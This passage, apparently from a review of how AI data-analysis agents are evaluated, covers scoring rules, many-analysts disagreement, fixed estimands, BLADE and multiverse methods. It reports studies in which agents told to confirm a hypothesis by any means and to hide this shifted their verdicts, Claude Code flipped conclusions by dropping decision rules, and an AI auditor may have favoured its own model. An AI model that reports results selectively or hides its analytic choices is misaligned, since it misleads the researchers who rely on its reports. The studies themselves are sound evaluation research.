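All four measures count each trial as a pass or a fail, so they ignore how close a failed trial came to passing. Graded scores keep this information but lose some of the information about consistency that pass^k provides. Lupidi and colleagues give 0 to the worst result seen on a task and 1 to the published record. An agent that matches the record in half its runs and crashes in the rest averages 0.5, the same as one that scores 0.5 in every run. A laboratory that can run an agent several times would want the first agent, but one that will use the result of a single run would probably prefer the second.

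Success rates also leave out cost. On HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini at low reasoning effort both solved 28 of ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks. The Claude run cost $33.37, or $1.19 per solved task, while the o4-mini run cost $3.95, or 14 cents per solved task. For the price of one attempt with Claude, a user could make eight with o4-mini, which would be a good bargain only if she could recognise a correct program.

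Pass-or-fail scoring also treats harmless and serious mistakes alike. DMAIC-Bench's automatic scoring fails an agent for running an analysis that an earlier check ruled out, whatever the agent's report says about it. Experts read a sample of 32 such failures. In 17, the agent drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence didn't support, which could lead a factory to change its production line for no reason. In the other 15, the agent left the invalid result out of its conclusions or used a substitute that the experts accepted, so the mistake only wasted a little computing time.

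Even a success rate for individual decisions can fall when serious mistakes become rarer. Peng and colleagues also ran the tasks with an added instruction that a justified early stop counts as completing the work. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23 to 79 per cent on decisions where it should stop or change course, but fell from 82 to 67 per cent on decisions where it should continue. A full set of tasks contains 52 decisions of the first kind and 248 of the second, so its overall accuracy fell from about 72 to 69 per cent. However, the number of times it wrongly continued or made another mistake after a failed check fell from about 40 to 11. The agent is better with the added instruction, despite its lower score, for a factory that loses an afternoon when a sound project stops early and a month's output when an unsound one goes ahead.

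## When valid analyses of the same data disagree

Two analyses of the same data can reach different conclusions even if neither contains a mistake. An analyst has to decide how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, and there is often more than one reasonable choice. Researchers documented this problem in their own work before agents could analyse data.

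### Twenty-nine answers to one question

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Every team got the same data on 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Twenty teams found a significant bias against darker-skinned players and nine did not.

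The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31 per cent higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain the differences in results.

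The 20-to-9 split overstates the disagreement. Two teams with the same estimate can reach opposite verdicts if one calculates a wider margin of error, and a non-significant result doesn't show that referees are unbiased. The research question was also vague about whether to adjust for a player's league or position, as *One data set, many analysts* points out. Without either adjustment, a team measures the overall gap in red cards. Making both brings it closer to measuring how referees treat similar players.

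The red-card question could be an unusually contentious case. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) tested how common such disagreement is by collecting 504 reanalyses of 100 published claims, with at least five analysts per claim. About 74 per cent of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 per cent found the opposite effect. All the analysts reached the original conclusion on 34 of the claims. If every claim had been equally robust, five analysts would all have reached it on only about 22 (100 × 0.74⁵), so some claims are more robust than others.

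### Fixing what the analysis should estimate

Suppose a benchmark asks three agents how much extra fertiliser raises yield on the 200 plots, and each correctly answers a different version of the question. One reports that the first 100 kilograms add 2.6 tonnes. Another compares doses of 100 and 200 kilograms at the same rainfall and reports a gain of 0.35 tonnes. The third compares the same two doses but ignores rainfall. It reports a gain of 0.75 tonnes if the plots with the higher dose also had 100 millimetres more rain, because the rain adds 0.4 tonnes.

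Benchmark makers can prevent this by fixing the estimand, as GeneBench does. If they ask for the average difference in yield between 100 and 200 kilograms at the same rainfall, the only right answer is 0.35, allowing for scatter in the data. Agents still have to choose how to model the curve and handle suspicious measurements, but their answers are now comparable.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used fixed estimands to measure how much AI analysts disagree, in 4,946 trials on three datasets.

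| Data | Hypothesis | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| The red-card file | Darker-skinned players get more red cards | Difference in the probability of a red card, after adjustment |
| A randomised experiment with programmers | AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer | Ratio of average completion times with and without AI, allowing for differences between programmers |
| US election surveys | People who watch more television news have policy views that better match their stated ideology | Change in the mismatch between the two, in standard deviations, per standard deviation of news watching |

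The analysts ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models. An AI auditor, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each trial and rejected those with invented results, the wrong estimand or unsuitable statistics. It passed 3,303 trials, or 67 per cent. Even among these, estimates for the survey question ranged from negative to positive.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the prompt, using five framings. One was neutral. The others told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false, told it that the hypothesis was true, asked it to search for the strongest defensible support, or told it to maximise the evidence by any means and not to mention this in its report. The share of "supported" verdicts rose by 34 percentage points on the survey data and by 66 on the programming experiment between the most sceptical framing and the most confirmation-seeking one. Only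 describing the hypothesis as likely or unlikely made much less difference.

The auditor rejected 57 per cent of trials under the most confirmation-seeking framing, compared with 23 per cent under the neutral one. These rejections narrowed the gap in verdicts but didn't close it. The auditor also rejected a smaller share of trials by its own model (18 per cent) than by any other, either because that model's work was better or because the auditor may have been biased towards it.

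### When the verdict moves but the estimates do not

An agent can also change its conclusion without changing its analysis. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. When prompted to select results that favoured the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 90 per cent of trials, up from 10 per cent, although the estimates hardly changed.

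To reach a verdict from many estimates, an analyst needs a decision rule, for example that at least four of six must be negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code flipped its verdicts by leaving out such a rule, not by adopting a weaker one. In Bertran and colleagues' red-card and programming tasks, by contrast, the confirmation-seeking prompts also produced lower p-values, so the agents had changed their analyses. A benchmark that records only the verdict can't distinguish a missing decision rule from a changed analysis. Its makers could record the estimates separately and require the agent to state its decision rule before it sees them.

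### Which choices matter

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the US stock market. Each agent estimated yearly trends in six properties of the market and chose for itself how to measure them. For each property, Gao and Xiao identified the single choice that best explained why the estimates differed.

| Property | Most important choice | Share of variance explained |
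|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread, the gap between buying and selling prices | Logarithms or original units | 88% |
| Price impact, how far a trade moves the price | Which measure to use | 62% |
| Volatility | Logarithms or original units | 21% |
| Market efficiency | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realised spread, what dealers earn after prices move | How to weight trades | 14% |

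Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1 per cent a year, while those that measured it in shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent. Both can be right, because share prices rose over the decade. Specifying the unit would remove nearly all of this disagreement. For the last three properties in the table, no single choice explains much of the spread, so more than one such instruction would be needed.

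Choices made while preparing the data can be harder to notice. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, asked six models to analyse public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to work out how often departments reappointed people, then test whether this rate was related to the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander made 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature, and measured four things:

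- completion, whether the code ran and produced the expected files
- validity, whether those files had the right columns and plausible values
- concordance, whether the results exactly matched one human's analysis
- consistency, how many of the ten attempts gave the same result.

The output was nearly always valid but often differed from the human's, especially in the early steps. The instructions didn't specify how to order records with tied dates or what to do with missing department names, and choices like these determined which appointments counted. The final estimates formed distinct clusters and differed in both sign and size. Most attempts found no significant relationship, as the human had, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion.

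*ForkSCOPE* looks for such choices in the code itself. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, used language models, with human review, to extract and group the decisions in 223 red-card analyses. Nineteen came from the human teams and 204 from Bertran and colleagues' trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Balaji and colleagues did not start from a fixed list of choices, because a third of the decisions that Bertran and colleagues had extracted didn't fit their list. To measure how divided the analysts were on a choice, they calculated an effective number of options:

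effective number = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the share of analyses that chose option i. An even split between two options gives 2, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 1.2. Seventeen choices had a value above 1.5 and appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses.

The choice of how to calculate standard errors influenced the AI analysts' verdicts the most. It can change whether a result is significant without changing the estimated effect. On analyses that Balaji and colleagues held back from the fit, the 17 choices together predicted only about 26 per cent of the variation in verdicts and 3 per cent of the variation in effect size, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Between 7 and 9 per cent of decisions appeared in the code but not in the report, so an LLM judge that reads only the report would miss them.

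Some variation between trials comes from mistakes, though. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), where agents reuse neuroscience datasets, over 20 per cent of subtasks changed by at least one grade between trials, and about 5 per cent went all the way from a match to incorrect. Many of these differences came from errors such as applying a common convention to a dataset that doesn't follow it.

### What a single reference answer marks wrong

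A benchmark that used the original papers' conclusions as reference answers would have failed about 26 per cent of the human reanalyses in Aczel and colleagues' study. If it had required effect sizes within 0.05 standard deviations of the originals, it would have failed 66 per cent. Some of those reanalyses probably contained errors, but analysts whose work their peers rated highly were no more likely to agree with the original paper than analysts whose work received medium ratings.

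A single reference answer can decide which model appears better without showing which agents are better analysts. Gao and Xiao repeated their experiment with 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. If the reference answer were the trend in shares, Codex would score 97 per cent on this question and Claude 40 per cent. If it were the trend in dollars, Codex would score 3 per cent and Claude up to 60 per cent.

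The Codex agents' consistency on this question would also earn them a high pass^k under the first reference answer, but it reflects a shared habit and is not evidence that shares are the right unit. Claude models have habits too. To measure market efficiency, 87 per cent of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation (how well one price change predicts the next), while all the Opus agents used the variance ratio. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, which the wording of the instructions may have encouraged, whereas 58 per cent of the human teams in an earlier study had used relative changes.

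Agents that read one another's work can come to agree without their results becoming more informative. After written reviews from other agents, 42 per cent of the Claude agents changed their measure, but the estimates stayed as spread out as before. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five top-rated reports. For trading volume, 87 per cent of the agents using dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those using shares switched to dollars. For market efficiency, most of the agents using autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio used in those reports. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were mostly imitating the reports. Running models from several companies is a better way to check for shared habits, though the models may still share some.

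### Reporting only the best trial

When several analyses are defensible, a researcher can run them all and publish the one she likes. If fertiliser had no effect on yield and she ran 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, she would have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false positive, the same as an agent that tests 20 false claims. She could then report any effect she found. The analysis in her report could be sound, but readers couldn't see that she had chosen it for its result.

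The 20 analyses are not independent, however, because they use the same 200 plots. If the best-fertilised plots happened to have slightly better soil, that coincidence will affect all 20. The chance of at least one false positive is 5 per cent if the analyses are identical, and about 22 per cent if they differ somewhat, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of test statistics. The 64 per cent figure is therefore too high for most sets of similar analyses, but an agent can try far more than 20. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per trial, so even someone who runs an agent only once may receive a result selected from many.

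If all 20 analyses find that fertiliser works, they don't amount to 20 independent confirmations, because they use the same data and any error in it could affect every one. More analyses can show how much the result depends on the analyst's choices, but only data from more plots can reduce the uncertainty from having measured just 200.

Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their prompts alongside their code and data. Readers could then see whether a researcher instructed the AI to find support for a hypothesis, but not whether the researcher ran a neutral prompt 20 times and kept one result. To detect that, they also need the number of runs and all the results.

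### Accepting several expert analyses

To build *BLADE*, the benchmark that credits several defensible analyses, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 experienced analysts to work independently on 12 research questions, including the red-card one. The analysts then judged one another's decisions and further options proposed by GPT-4, which produced 536 accepted decisions. The agent must submit its variables, a statistical model and code that prepares the data, and each part can earn credit by matching any accepted decision.

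For example, an agent might decide that a player's physical presence could influence referees, and so calculate body mass index from height and weight. An LLM judge checks whether any expert used an equivalent variable. A program checks the data preparation by comparing the resulting columns, so an agent can get credit for different code that produces the same values. The agent also gets partial credit for correct early steps if a later one is wrong.

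The score is an F1, as in DiscoveryBench, but with coverage in place of recall. Precision is the share of the agent's decisions that match an accepted one. Coverage is the share of accepted decisions that the agent finds over ten trials. An agent with 60 per cent precision and 20 per cent coverage scores 30. The best score in 2024 was 44.8, by GPT-4o with the ReAct scaffold. Language models that wrote their analysis in one go, without running code, covered less than 13 per cent of the accepted statistical models. Most wrote basic analyses and repeated them.

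Coverage is a good measure for a laboratory that wants to see the range of possible analyses, but a poor one if the laboratory wants a single sound analysis, because an agent that always chose the best method would lose marks for never trying the others. *BLADE* also gives no credit for a good idea that none of its experts accepted. Because it matches decisions separately, it could give credit for a combination that makes no sense. For example, an analyst can reasonably adjust yield for rainfall before fitting a model, or include rainfall in the model, but has no reason to do both.

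*BLADE* also doesn't score how the agent interprets its results, so it would have missed the failure that Alizadeh and colleagues found, in which the conclusion reversed even though the analysis barely changed.

### Scoring the whole distribution

Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times and reporting all the results. In Gao and Xiao's more systematic method, one agent lists the possible analysis choices for a published study, another rejects the invalid ones, and a program runs combinations of the rest. They applied this to ten papers, at a median cost of $56 each. For nine papers, more than 60 per cent of the analyses agreed with the direction of the main published result. But for eight papers, fewer than half of the analyses both agreed with the direction and found a significant effect.

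These percentages are the share of the chosen analyses that support a finding, not the probability that it is true. One paper's conclusion held in 58 per cent of analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2 per cent of those that used an alternative. If each definition accounts for half the analyses, the overall figure is 30 per cent. Adding two near-copies of the alternative definition would lower it to 16 per cent without adding any evidence. The percentages also depend on choices applied to every analysis. For one paper, an agent chose the same significance test for all 180 analyses, and none passed it.

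Somebody therefore has to decide which analyses belong in the distribution. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* argues that a collection of analyses can't support a serious statistical inference unless the analyses share a coherent estimand. For example, averaging the trends in dollars and shares would give a number that describes neither trend. Automating the decision doesn't make it reliable. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used a single AI auditor to rate the options and ran each paper only once, so it is unclear whether another run would have produced the same list.

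Benchmark makers could score an agent's distribution of answers by comparing it with the distribution from human experts. Alizadeh and colleagues did this for seven measures of support for social policy. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On support for government job provision, the gap was about 0.2 for both Claude Code and Codex, too small to distinguish from chance. On a scale that combined several policies, the gaps were 0.38 and 0.35, respectively, and both were significant. Such a score accepts a range of answers, but it would also reward an agent for making the same mistakes as the experts.

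Simulated data would allow a test that doesn't depend on experts. The makers of the fertiliser task could generate 1,000 new files from the hidden rule, run the agent's finished program on each, and count how often its 95 per cent interval contains the true difference between the two doses. Any sound method should succeed about 950 times, whichever defensible choices the agent made. The makers could also compare the widths of the intervals to see which methods are more precise. They would have to rerun the whole agent on the new files, not just its program, to catch an agent that chose its method based on the result.
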